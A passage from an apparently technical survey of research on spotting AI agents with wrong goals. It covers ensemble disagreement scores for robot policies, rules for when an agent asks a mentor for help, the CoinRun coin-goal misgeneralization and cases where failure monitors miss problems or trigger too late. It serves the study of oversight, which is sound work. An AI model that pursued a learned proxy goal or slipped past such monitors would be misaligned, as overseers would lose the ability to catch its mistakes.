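FIPER caught 91% of the failures but also raised an alarm in 35% of the successful runs. Raising an alarm when either score was high caught every failure but flagged 95% of the successes. Two of the three ways of setting the alarm threshold have a proven limit on false alarms in familiar, successful runs. The figures above come from the third, which performed best but has no such guarantee. None of the three has a proven limit on missed failures, because that would require calibrating on examples of failure.

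### Comparing two robot policies

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Many such models use flow matching, which starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a finished chunk of movements. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, which is the direction and speed to move the noise next. Calculating the probability of a finished chunk takes a lot of computation, so engineers can't easily use the entropy formulas above.

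Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compare velocities instead. They prove that, under some regularity conditions, the KL divergence between two such policies is

KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) = ∫ s/(1 − s) · E‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds,

where s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished chunk), u₁ and u₂ are the two velocities at the same point, and E averages over points that π₁ passes through. In practice they start both policies from the same noise, measure the gap between their velocities at a few steps and average over both orders. They call the result velocity-field disagreement.

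As with the overconfident reference policies described earlier, a given gap between two policies raises the score much more when both are precise than when both vary widely. The score is also at least as large as the mutual information. For example, two members that assign 99% probability to opposite actions have a KL divergence of 4.5 nats and a mutual information of 0.64 nats.

To save money, they fine-tuned two copies of an existing pretrained model on the same data in different orders. They tested failure detection on a simulated pushing task, on simulated household tasks with changed layouts, camera angles and other conditions, and on three real-robot tasks with unfamiliar objects such as fruit in the background. The two-policy score's balanced accuracy was 64%, 79% and 73% respectively, averaging 72%. The next best method, a detector of unfamiliar images, averaged 64%, and action-chunk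 entropy, which had done well on the five tasks of 2025, averaged 61%. The main advantage of the two-policy score was fewer false alarms. It raised no alarm on 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for the image detectors. Combined with its average accuracy of 72%, the 81% figure implies that it missed more than a third of the failures.

The table gives their measurements of cost on the real-robot runs.

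| Policies compared | Balanced accuracy | Added time per decision | Time relative to one policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fine-tuned copies | 78% | 251 ms | 2.48 times |
| Two fine-tuned copies | 73% | 89 ms | 1.53 times |
| Two fine-tuned copies, minimal sampling | 70% | 32 ms | 1.19 times |
| One policy and a randomly altered copy, minimal sampling | 68% | 29 ms | 1.17 times |

The altered copy needs no training and is only two points less accurate than a fine-tuned copy at the same level of sampling. Increasing the ensemble from two members to four raises accuracy by five points but nearly triples the added time.

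### What the scores respond to

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, independently reproduced part of this work on ten simulated household tasks. The original study had ranked tasks by disagreement and by success rate to check whether tasks with more disagreement had lower success rates. It got a score of 0.71, where 1 would mean the two rankings agreed perfectly. Keller and colleagues got 0.75, but counting how many demonstrations of each task the policy had seen scored higher, at 0.82.

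Much of this came from the way the experiment was set up. At the start, the policy had seen demonstrations of only three of the ten tasks and almost always failed the other seven. Disagreement separated the two groups well, which is useful for a robot in a new home, where nobody can look up how many demonstrations it has seen of a task. Within a single task, disagreement hardly helped predict which runs would fail. Keller and colleagues measured this with AUROC, which is roughly the probability that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one. The two-policy score reached 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting position.

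With deliberately changed images and instructions, the starting positions within a task differed more, and the AUROC rose to 0.75. A score computed beforehand can evidently identify risky situations when the risk is visible at the start.

The same study shows how one policy's entropy can be mistaken for epistemic uncertainty. Before the policy had seen the seven missing tasks, its action-chunk entropy was higher on them, and the rank correlation between entropy and lack of demonstrations was 0.64. After ten rounds of added demonstrations, that correlation fell to 0.21, while the two-policy score's correlation was still 0.82. The policy happened to spread its actions more widely on tasks it didn't know, but nothing in its training ensures this.

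Keller and colleagues question whether a second policy is needed. They instead compare the network's internal representation of a new situation with its representations of the training demonstrations. The score is close to 0 when the new representation is very near one from the demonstrations, and close to 1 when it is far from all of them. It predicted failure about as well as the two-policy score, and slightly better in some tests. Scoring 500 starting positions took 0.8 minutes of GPU time with the faster version of their method and 38.8 minutes with the two-policy score. Over 15 rounds of collecting demonstrations, the totals were about 15 minutes for the faster version and 15 hours for the two-policy score, including training the second policy.

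However, this alternative measures only whether a situation is unfamiliar. In Keller and colleagues' tests, some changes that it detected almost perfectly lowered the robot's success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. It also can't show when two policies trained on the same data would act differently, and detecting such differences is the reason to use an ensemble when the goal is in doubt.

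### Altering a finished network

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make their ensemble without any training. They take one finished model and create four copies, adding random numbers to some of the weights in each. All five start from the same noise, so differences between their movements come only from the weights. The score is the variance among the five,

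u = average over steps h and movement dimensions j of Var(a⁽¹⁾ₕⱼ, …, a⁽⁵⁾ₕⱼ),

and the robot carries out only the original model's movements. Using the same noise also reduces the problem of several good actions, since the copies will usually head for the same side of an obstacle. It doesn't remove it, because a small change in the weights can still tip one copy to the other side.

They ran 6,000 simulated episodes in which they had moved objects, replaced the surroundings or changed the objects' colour, texture or size. Disagreement among the altered copies predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.866. They also used the same formula to measure one policy's own spread, keeping the weights fixed and varying the noise. This score averaged 0.814 and was lower than the altered copies' score in all 12 groups of tests, which is fairly direct evidence that differences between models carry information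 that one model's randomness doesn't. But action-chunk entropy, which also uses a single policy, averaged 0.843 and beat the altered copies in six of the 12 groups, so the gain over a good single-policy score is small for detecting failures in general.

On a real robot trained to put a green cup in a box and tested with a black cup, the altered copies scored 0.862 and a detector of unfamiliar images scored 0.948. Lee and Har suggest that anything unfamiliar is likely to cause failure when there is a single task in a fixed setting.

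The method avoids a second training run, but every decision requires five runs of the model instead of one. Two runs are nearly as good, with an average AUROC of 0.852. The method's performance also depends on how much the engineers alter the weights. The best setting was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot, where a setting of 0.3 reduced the AUROC to 0.40, worse than chance. To choose these settings, Lee and Har needed examples of failed runs, which engineers may not have for the failures they most want to avoid.

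*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) addresses a related problem, that random changes also damage the network where it used to work. In each copy of the network, the method alters one layer, then refits the next so that its outputs on training examples stay almost the same. The copies therefore agree on familiar inputs. On a new input, they differ only to the extent that the alteration's effect there can't be predicted from its effect on the training examples.

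Training 50 small networks took 47 to 62 times as much computation as building 50 members this way. For an image classifier that took 8,010 seconds to train, building the 50 members added at most about 100 seconds, while training them separately would have taken about 111 hours. Running the members takes the same amount of computation either way.

Quint tested the method on predicting the motion of simulated robots and on classifying images, but not on choosing actions. For three simulated robots, it separated familiar movements from random ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.98 or more. For a humanoid robot, the AUROC was 0.343, so the ensemble was usually less uncertain about random movements than familiar ones. Quint points out that a shift in the inputs need not increase disagreement.

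### Moved targets and changed instructions

In most of these tests, a run counts as a failure if the robot doesn't finish its task, whether it fumbled or competently did something else. A few tests come closer to the problem of a wrong goal. In one of Lee and Har's episodes, the robot had to put a bowl on a plate that they had moved. It grasped the bowl correctly but put it down where the plate used to be, much as the CoinRun agents ran to where the coin used to be. The disagreement among the altered copies passed the alarm threshold before the robot failed.

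That was one example, and the four groups of tests with moved objects gave mixed results. The AUROC was 0.961, 0.891 and 0.852 in three of them but 0.640 in the fourth, where the robot succeeded in 21% of runs. In that group, action-chunk entropy scored 0.428 and the spread of one policy's movements scored 0.484. Both are below chance, so the policy's actions tended to vary slightly less in failed runs than in successful ones.

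Keller and colleagues changed the written instruction while the robot was working and measured how reliably the two-policy score distinguished the next 50 steps from the same steps of an undisturbed run. The AUROC was 0.92 when they switched to another task's instruction. In eight of the ten tasks, however, the new instruction named objects that weren't there, which makes the mismatch easier to detect. The AUROC was 0.90 for a heavily reworded instruction with the same meaning, but only 0.63 when the new instruction told the robot not to do the task. A plausible explanation is that neither policy had learned to act on the words "do not", so both mostly carried on as before.

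## When an agent asks for help, and whether it asks in time

To use a disagreement score, someone has to decide how high it must be before the agent stops or asks for help. That decision depends on things the score doesn't measure: how much harm a mistake would do, how reliable the mentor is and whether the agent can wait for an answer.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the agent's preferred action is wrong with probability p, and the mentor's choice would be wrong with probability m. If a mistake does harm H and a question costs c, the agent should ask when

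(p − m) · H > c.

If the mentor never errs, this becomes p > c/H. Suppose a question takes two minutes of the mentor's time. A clumsy reply to an email takes ten minutes to put right, so an office assistant should ask if there is more than a 20% chance that its reply is clumsy. A deleted contract takes 5,000 minutes to put right, so the assistant should ask if there is more than a 0.04% chance that deleting is wrong.

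At best, an ensemble helps to estimate p. Suppose eight of ten members would open a reply with "Dear" and two with "Hello", and eight would file another email while two would delete it. The mutual information is 0.50 nats in both cases. Without an objective, the agent can't work out H, so it can't tell the harmless disagreement from the serious one. If its threshold is strict enough to prevent wrong deletions, it will ask about nearly every greeting. If the threshold is loose enough to avoid those questions, the agent may delete important emails, such as contracts, without asking.

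Engineers can supply part of H by hand, for example with a rule that the assistant always asks before it deletes, pays or publishes anything. Such rules are part of a written objective, and they cover only the harms that somebody thought of. In CoinRun, for example, nobody would have thought to include running to the right.

### When waiting is safe

An agent that asks for help also has to choose what to do until the answer arrives. Doing nothing is safe if the situation will stay safe without the agent until the mentor answers. An unsent email can usually wait an hour, unless there is a deadline. A robot arm can safely stop while holding an empty cup, but not halfway through pouring. A car at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres in the five seconds a distracted driver might need to take over, so it would have to ask well before a difficult stretch of road.

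Most of the work below leaves this problem out by assuming that the mentor answers within the same time step and that the agent carries out the mentor's action as if it were its own choice. The results therefore concern whether the agent asks at the right step, and they rest on optimistic assumptions about what happens after it asks.

An uncertain agent also has more options than acting or stopping. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that an uncertain robot should not always stop, because some uncertainty can be resolved with a one-sentence question ("left or right?"), while other uncertainty requires a person to take the controls. Their robot chooses between asking a question and handing over control according to the kind of uncertainty.

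### A limit on doubt

An early rule for handing over control came from imitation learning. In DAgger, a learner and a mentor control the same system during training, the mentor labels every situation with the right action, and the learner retrains on the growing dataset. The learner has to act some of the time to see the situations its own mistakes lead to, but it may crash when it does.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, let the learner act only if it passes two tests. Its average action must be close to the mentor's, and the variance among the members of an ensemble must be low:

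‖ā − a_mentor‖² ≤ τ and variance ≤ χ.

An earlier rule used the first test alone. Menda and colleagues object that a fixed τ is too strict in open space and too lax beside a wall, where a small steering error can cause a crash. The learner may also match the mentor by chance in a situation it knows nothing about.

The variance test is meant to make the rule stricter near danger. It relies on the mentor keeping away from failures, so that unfamiliar situations are likely to be closer to failure than familiar ones. If the mentor does, high variance indicates a high cost of error as well as a high chance of it, which in effect supplies the missing H. Menda and colleagues report that the combined rule was safer and trained better learners than other versions of DAgger in simulations of a pendulum and a running robot.

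Only the variance test can be used once the mentor stops watching every step, because the first test requires the mentor's action. The assumption behind the variance test is plausible for crashes and falls, but less so for a wrong goal, which an agent can pursue in familiar surroundings.

### Calibrating the threshold

When χ is chosen by hand, there is no guarantee about how often the agent will act wrongly. Conformal prediction provides one by setting the threshold from labelled examples. Yuan and colleagues apply it to a robot that samples ten plans from its policy. A learned simulator predicts where each plan leads, and a vision-language model describes each predicted outcome. A second vision-language model then estimates the probability that each description is the best match for the user's instruction, and the probability that the answer is "none of the above".

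To calibrate the system, they collected 80 examples, each pairing a starting scene with an instruction, and labelled the correct options at each step. Each example's score is 1 minus the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option during the run. For a target of 85%, the method sorts the 80 scores and takes the 69th smallest, because 0.85 × 81 rounds up to 69. If a new case comes from the same source as the other 80, its score is equally likely to take any of the 81 places in the ranking. It is therefore no higher than the 69th with probability at least 69/81, or 85.2%.

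If the 69th score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. When a user tells it to "move the cup to a bin", it might give 0.55 to the left bin, 0.35 to the right bin and 0.10 to "none of the above", so it keeps two options and asks which bin the user means. If it keeps only one plan, it carries that plan out. If it keeps only "none of the above", it asks a person to take over and show it what to do, and later trains on the demonstration.

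They tested this in one simulated task and on a real robot arm that put a cup in a bin or a table leg in a hole. The table gives the average share of each run during which a person had to intervene, counting each spoken question as one step.

| Task | Calibrated robot | Person decides when to step in | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Table leg in hole | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
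| Simulated nut on peg | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

EnsembleDAgger asked for the most help because its members often disagreed harmlessly, for example about how to grasp a cup. The calibrated robot compares outcomes, so it ignores such differences.

It can do this because it has a written objective, the user's instruction. Yuan and colleagues have the model list possible hidden intentions with a probability for each, then score the plans under every one. For example, a user might ask for a block to be put in the hole on the side of "my dominant hand" when all ten plans use the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the model confidently picks the right-hand hole. If it first gives a 10% chance to the user being left-handed, it also gives about 10% to "none of the above", because no plan uses the left-hand hole. This method hedges over goals that a language model infers from the instruction, so it doesn't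 carry over to a policy whose goal nobody has stated.

The guarantee assumes that the written descriptions match what the plans would do, and that the calibration examples come from the same distribution as the cases in use. A distribution shift breaks the second assumption. If engineers calibrated a CoinRun agent on levels with the coin at the end, they would have no guarantee on levels with the coin elsewhere.

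The 85% is also an average over cases. If the robot always got one kind of case wrong, and that kind made up one case in twenty, the robot could still meet the target. The guarantee doesn't limit how much harm those cases do.

### Mentors who tire

The rule for asking also depends on m, the mentor's chance of being wrong. In classification, researchers usually treat all mistakes as equally bad and assume no penalty for asking, so the rule no longer includes H and c. A program should then defer to the mentor whenever the mentor is at least as likely to be right as the program's best guess.

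Most such systems treat the mentor's reliability as constant. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. A program that correctly clears 78% of healthy cases should defer to them in the early morning but decide for itself by late morning.

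Mou and colleagues add a network that tracks whether the mentor's recent answers were right. They tested it mainly on simulated mentors, whose accuracy followed the recorded decline of real people. On an image-labelling task with the mentor whose accuracy fell most sharply, the network raised the combined accuracy of program and mentor from 90.4% to 93.7%. The gain was about the same, at 3.8 points, when they replayed the real answers of the person that mentor was based on. However, the system receives the mentor's answers only when it defers, so once it stops deferring it can't detect that the mentor has recovered.

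This way of deferring depends on the program's confidence being accurate. A CoinRun agent that gives running right a probability of 0.99 would compare that figure with a mentor's 0.83 and never ask. Tracking the mentor's fatigue can then make matters worse, because every drop in the mentor's reliability gives more control to an agent with the wrong goal. Mou and colleagues recognize a version of this risk and recommend that experts always be able to override the system.

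### How many questions safety takes

An agent might avoid relying on its own confidence by asking for help whenever it lacks a good precedent from a mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out how many questions this takes. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks. The mentor, whose policy is fixed, shows the right action when asked. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these chances is the chance of surviving the whole run. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

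The agent never learns how risky its actions were, since in real life people see only whether a disaster happened. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization in place of an objective. This means that copying the mentor's action from one situation in another raises the risk by at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant the agent doesn't need to know.

Their first theorem shows that for any agent whose share of steps spent asking for help tends to zero, there are problems in which its regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer. In those problems, the agent almost certainly won't survive a long run that the mentor would certainly survive.

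The proof represents situations as numbers between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section gives no information about any other. Suppose a run has a trillion steps, the agent asks a million questions and there are a billion sections. The agent has asked about at most 0.1% of the sections, so it guesses nearly everywhere and is wrong about half the time. With L = 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of one in four billion. The risks from 500 billion wrong actions add up to 125, so the chance of surviving is about e^(−125).

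This is a worst case, and the mentor in it behaves very strangely, with a billion unrelated habits. The second theorem assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is learnable in the standard sense. Roughly, this means that a learner who saw the right action after every step would make only a limited number of mistakes. A driver who always brakes within some fixed distance of an obstacle is a simple example, provided the situations are reasonably spread out. (The exact conditions are a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with situations that don't concentrate on a few points. Both dimensions measure how many patterns of behaviour a class can produce.)

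The algorithm keeps a weighted list of policies that approximates the class. On a small share of steps, chosen at random, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently from the mentor. On the other steps, it draws a policy from the list. If the mentor has taken the action that policy proposes in a sufficiently similar situation, the agent takes it; otherwise, it asks the mentor.

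The random questions limit how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the distance check limits how much risk each difference adds. When a single number describes the situation, an agent running for a million steps asks at random on 10% of them and requires a precedent within a distance of 0.0001. If we ignore constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of up to 0.0001, for a total of at most 1%. Over a trillion steps, it asks at random on 1% of them and requires a precedent within 0.00000001. It then makes about 10,000 mistakes, but the total added risk falls to at most 0.01%.

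The share of steps on which the agent asks for help and the total added risk therefore both tend to zero as the planned run gets longer. Like the pessimistic imitator, this agent asks less and less often, but it mostly measures distances, which takes far less computation than weighing every program.

In theory, local generalization also resolves the trouble with greetings and contracts. An action that is harmless in one situation can't be disastrous when copied to a close one, so the agent can limit the harm without knowing what the harm is. Plaut and colleagues prove that some assumption like this is necessary, even when the class is learnable.

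But the distance has to reflect the differences that matter to the goal. A level with the coin in the middle must count as far from a level with the coin at the end, even though the two pictures differ in only a few pixels. If the measured distance between them is small, the agent will find a precedent for running right and won't ask for help.

### When mistakes cannot be undone

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still do its job badly. In the setting above, the agent and the mentor also face the same situations in the same order, although a real agent's actions change what it faces next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that pursue a reward, take actions with lasting effects and never get to start again.

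Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that has to try both can't recover from the bad one. This problem doesn't show up in some earlier theories, which compare the agent with an ideal policy only in the situations the agent reaches. Every action behind the bad door is equally poor, so an agent stuck there counts as doing as well as possible. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's whole run with the run the mentor would have had from the same starting point.

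They prove that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. One irreversible mistake can reduce the agent's reward at every later step, so the loss over T steps can be about T times the total added risk. If that risk is 1% over a million steps, the agent loses at most about 10,000 of a possible million points. The average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both tend to zero.

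In a run of T steps, the number of questions the agent asks grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the agent asks about 32,000 questions in a million steps with one dimension, 530,000 with ten and 930,000 with a hundred, by which point it is asking the mentor for help at nearly every step.

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It asks too many questions, and it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has. It also has to know the class of policies that the mentor's policy belongs to. They expect that a dataset of the mentor's past behaviour would greatly reduce the number of questions, since the agent would no longer need to ask about every region. The agent also does only as well as its mentor. The algorithm assumes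 that the mentor's policy is fixed, which is false if the mentor tires over a morning, as the radiologists did.

### Asking at the wall

Trinh and colleagues tested asking for help in CoinRun. They trained one agent on the ordinary levels and a second agent, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever it asked for help, the mentor chose the first agent's action for that one time step.

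The agent asked for help when its action probabilities looked uncertain by one of five measures: the highest probability among the actions, the probability of the action it had drawn, the raw network output for each of those two actions, and the entropy of the probabilities. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from the training levels, so a threshold at the 20th percentile would have triggered a request on 20% of the steps there. They did not fix how much a question should count against the agent, and compared methods that asked equally often.

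All five measures did better than never asking, and about equally well. But the agent asked mostly at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. In training, the level always ended at the wall with a reward, so standing there with nothing happening was unfamiliar. Jumping over a platform was routine, whether or not there was a coin on it.

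The agent's overall level of uncertainty did not reveal the change either. With a threshold at a given percentile of its uncertainty in the training levels, the agent asked for help on almost exactly the same percentage of steps in the new levels as in training, so an engineer watching the rate of questions would have had no reason to suspect that anything had changed.

In this test, asking at random, with the same probability at every step, did significantly better than using any of the five uncertainty measures to decide when to ask. The likely reason is timing. Suppose the agent is near the coin for ten steps. If it asks at random on 20% of steps, it has an 89% chance of getting help at least once during those ten. If it waits until it reaches the wall to ask, that chance is close to zero.

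Trinh and colleagues next tried to detect unusual situations directly with an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD. It trains a network to map familiar observations into as small a sphere as possible, then scores each new observation by its distance from the centre. It barely beat the five uncertainty measures when applied to the raw images, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. It did clearly better on the agent's internal representation, taken from the second-to-last layer of its network, but still only roughly matched asking for help at random. They also found no link between its requests for help and the appearance of a coin in the middle of a level.

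To see how much better an agent could do, they trained two "skyline" policies on the test levels themselves to choose, at each step, whether the agent or the mentor would act. Engineers couldn't use this method in practice, because it requires training on the situations they failed to foresee. Both skylines far outperformed every other method, as well as the mentor playing alone. The table shows how often each one asked for help.

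| Input to the skyline policy | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that saw the images consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The one that saw only the agent's internal representation seemed to ignore the coin and asked near ledges. Many of the coins in its training levels lay on ledges, so the mentor's help with a jump there often led to the coin.

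Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin. In training, the coin's position never changed what the agent should do, so training didn't teach the network to track it. A method that relies on such a network can't react to the coin, however well engineers set the threshold.

This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that their own agent's critic gave the same estimates with and without a coin in view. The evidence is indirect, though. The second skyline found a strategy that worked well without the coin, but information about the coin may still have been in the network and only harder to use. A more direct test would be to train a small network to locate the coin from the agent's internal representation.

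The second skyline's success is partly encouraging, because well-timed help made up for a wrong goal even though the policy that asked for it apparently didn't detect the coin. But that policy learned where to ask from the new levels, which a deployed agent can't do in advance.

### Nineteen other environments

A larger comparison shows that the problem isn't limited to one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for methods that decide at every step whether an agent or a mentor should be in control. The paper compares 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, 11 of the ProcGen video games and simulated robot tasks, and evaluates more than 2,600 policies.

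For each step under the mentor's control, their score subtracts a fraction α of the mentor's average reward per step. If the mentor usually earns 10 points in 100 steps and α is 0.5, the agent loses 0.05 points per step of help, so an agent that gets the coin after 40 steps of help scores 8. At α = 1, an agent that hands over the whole task scores about zero. They average the results over a range of α because users will value a mentor's time differently.

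Choosing a threshold is hard because the agent has to set it before it meets either the mentor or the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues simulate this situation on the training tasks. They train a weak copy of the agent on only a few tasks, use the finished agent as its mentor, and pick the threshold that works best for this pair. The simulation requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do on the new tasks, which engineers often won't have. Still, the resulting threshold was usually good enough, since replacing it with one chosen on the real test tasks made little difference in most environments. CoinRun was one of the exceptions.

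No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random was again among the strongest. Simple measures of the agent's confidence clearly beat Deep SVDD in ten environments, whereas Deep SVDD had done at least slightly better in the test with moved coins. This may be because the benchmark's new tasks, which include larger mazes, blocks in new colours and harder levels of CoinRun, are likely to make an agent struggle and its probabilities less certain. In the test with moved coins, by contrast, an agent with the wrong goal doesn't struggle until it reaches the wall.

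As in the earlier study, policies trained on the test tasks with the mentor present did much better in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that the main weakness of current methods is their simplicity, because a single threshold on a single score can't express a good strategy for asking. In 15 environments, the policies trained on the test tasks did better when they could see the raw observations alongside or instead of the agent's internal features or action probabilities. This suggests that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't develop an easily readable signal of when it needs help, which supports the explanation for CoinRun.

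Both studies took their signals from one trained policy or from the observations. Neither measured disagreement within an ensemble, so they don't show whether an ensemble would ask for help before it passed the coin.

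## Whether separately trained policies learn the same wrong goal

Comparing ensemble members can reveal a wrong goal only if separate training runs sometimes produce different goals. There are reasonable arguments for and against expecting this.

### Chance or shared preference

If two goals earn the same reward in every training level, which one a policy learns should depend on chance. Separately trained policies should therefore learn different goals and disagree in situations where those goals require different actions.

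Ensemble members usually share an architecture, a training algorithm and data, which make some goals easier to learn than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that rely on simpler features than the intended goal, or that the agents can make progress on more often. If running right is easier to learn with one random seed than finding the coin, it is probably easier with other seeds too.

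Suppose each run has a 2% chance of learning the intended goal and otherwise learns the same proxy. The chance that all runs miss the intended goal is about 90% with five runs (0.98⁵) and about 13% with a hundred. It takes 149 runs for a 95% chance that at least one learns it. Even then, the disagreement is easy to overlook if only one member differs. If one member in a hundred turns back for the coin and the others run on, the mutual information is only 0.056 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split. A rule that requires unanimity would detect the disagreement, but a threshold loose enough to ignore harmless differences might not.

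This is slightly too pessimistic, because two wrong goals can also conflict with each other. But the conflict helps only if it appears before the agent makes its mistake. In CoinRun, "reach the wall" and "keep moving right" require different actions only at the wall, after the agent has passed the coin.

Suppose each of five policies in an ensemble errs on 10% of inputs after a distribution shift. If their errors are independent, all five err together on 0.001% of inputs. But if a common cause, such as a shortcut that every run learns, accounts for 8 of those 10 percentage points, they err together on 8%. Disagreement then flags only a fifth of any policy's errors. Adding more policies of this kind doesn't help, because they make the same mistakes on that 8%.

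### The colour a maze agent looks for

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on how random seeds affect the goals agents learn. It revisits the maze experiment in which agents trained to reach a yellow line later preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the game shrinks each picture before the agent sees it, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. Some of the apparent preference for the gem may have come from agents that couldn't see the line.

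They redrew the objects, fixed the maze at 5 by 5 squares and removed the dead ends. This cut a training run from 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. Competent agents stepped on an unwanted object by accident about 20% of the time, so reaching one object first in 80% of levels counted as a full preference for it.

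The experimenters first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference but were still competent. When the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents now preferred the line, while others still went for the gem.

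The likely explanation is that the agents receive each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the green grid chose the green line, while agents relying on the red grid, where that line doesn't appear, chose the gem. They think the textured backgrounds made the results of the red and green tests differ, and the results were much more alike with plain black backgrounds.

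On black backgrounds, 100 new agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, though many had no strong preference. If half of all runs preferred each line, the five members of an ensemble would all choose the same one only about 6% of the time. An agent's choice between the two lines explained 56% of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore an arbitrary choice of grid.

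Some outcomes were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. If the true rate is one in 512, a ten-member ensemble has about a 2% chance of including such an agent, and an ensemble would need about 355 members for a 50% chance.

These experiments show that the seed alone can change which object a competent agent pursues, and that whether an ensemble disagrees depends on the distribution shift. Five agents drawn from the first 100 would usually have all chosen the gem over a red line. An engineer who ran only that test would have had no reason to expect the agents to split when the line was green.

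The mazes are tiny and the colours are pure, so the results may not carry over to richer environments. One result also doesn't fit the explanation. A red line on a black background appears in only one grid, so agents trained on it should have had no choice about which grid to use. Yet they split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't know why.

### Failures that repeat across seeds

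Langosco and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, in less detail. They report that the misgeneralized behaviour was consistent across multiple training seeds, but don't say how many seeds they used. The number matters because a few matching runs are weak evidence that other runs would match too. If five runs all learn the same proxy, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 45% of runs would learn something else. With ten matching runs, the limit is about 26%.

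Two of their other experiments suggest that a shared preference can be strong. In one, they trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In the other, they trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always worked. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

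In the other experiment, agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. This is probably because agents pick up keys more often than they earn rewards, so collecting keys is easier to learn.

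The CoinRun failure may repeat across runs for a related reason. If training never requires a network to track the coin, as Trinh and colleagues' results suggest, a hundred runs could all fail to track it. The red and green grids differed from this case because both showed the yellow line clearly, so chance could decide between them.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Supervised learning offers larger samples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On ordinary test examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

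They then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to make shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that the first sentence implies the second if it contains all of the second sentence's words. This fails when the subject and object swap places, because "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." The copies' accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0% to 66%. The best and worst copies gave different answers on about two thirds of these pairs, so an ensemble containing both would have flagged many of them.

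The same shortcut also fails on passive sentences, but there the copies failed together. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers." No copy got more than 4% of these pairs right, and the average was 1%. A typical group of five would therefore agree on the wrong answer at least 95% of the time. An engineer who had tested the ensemble on swapped subjects and found useful disagreement could easily have trusted it on passives as well.

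On the ordinary test, all 100 copies also got the same 526 of 9,815 examples wrong. That is about a third of the roughly 1,570 errors a typical copy made. Some of these examples have doubtful labels, so the copies may have been right about those.

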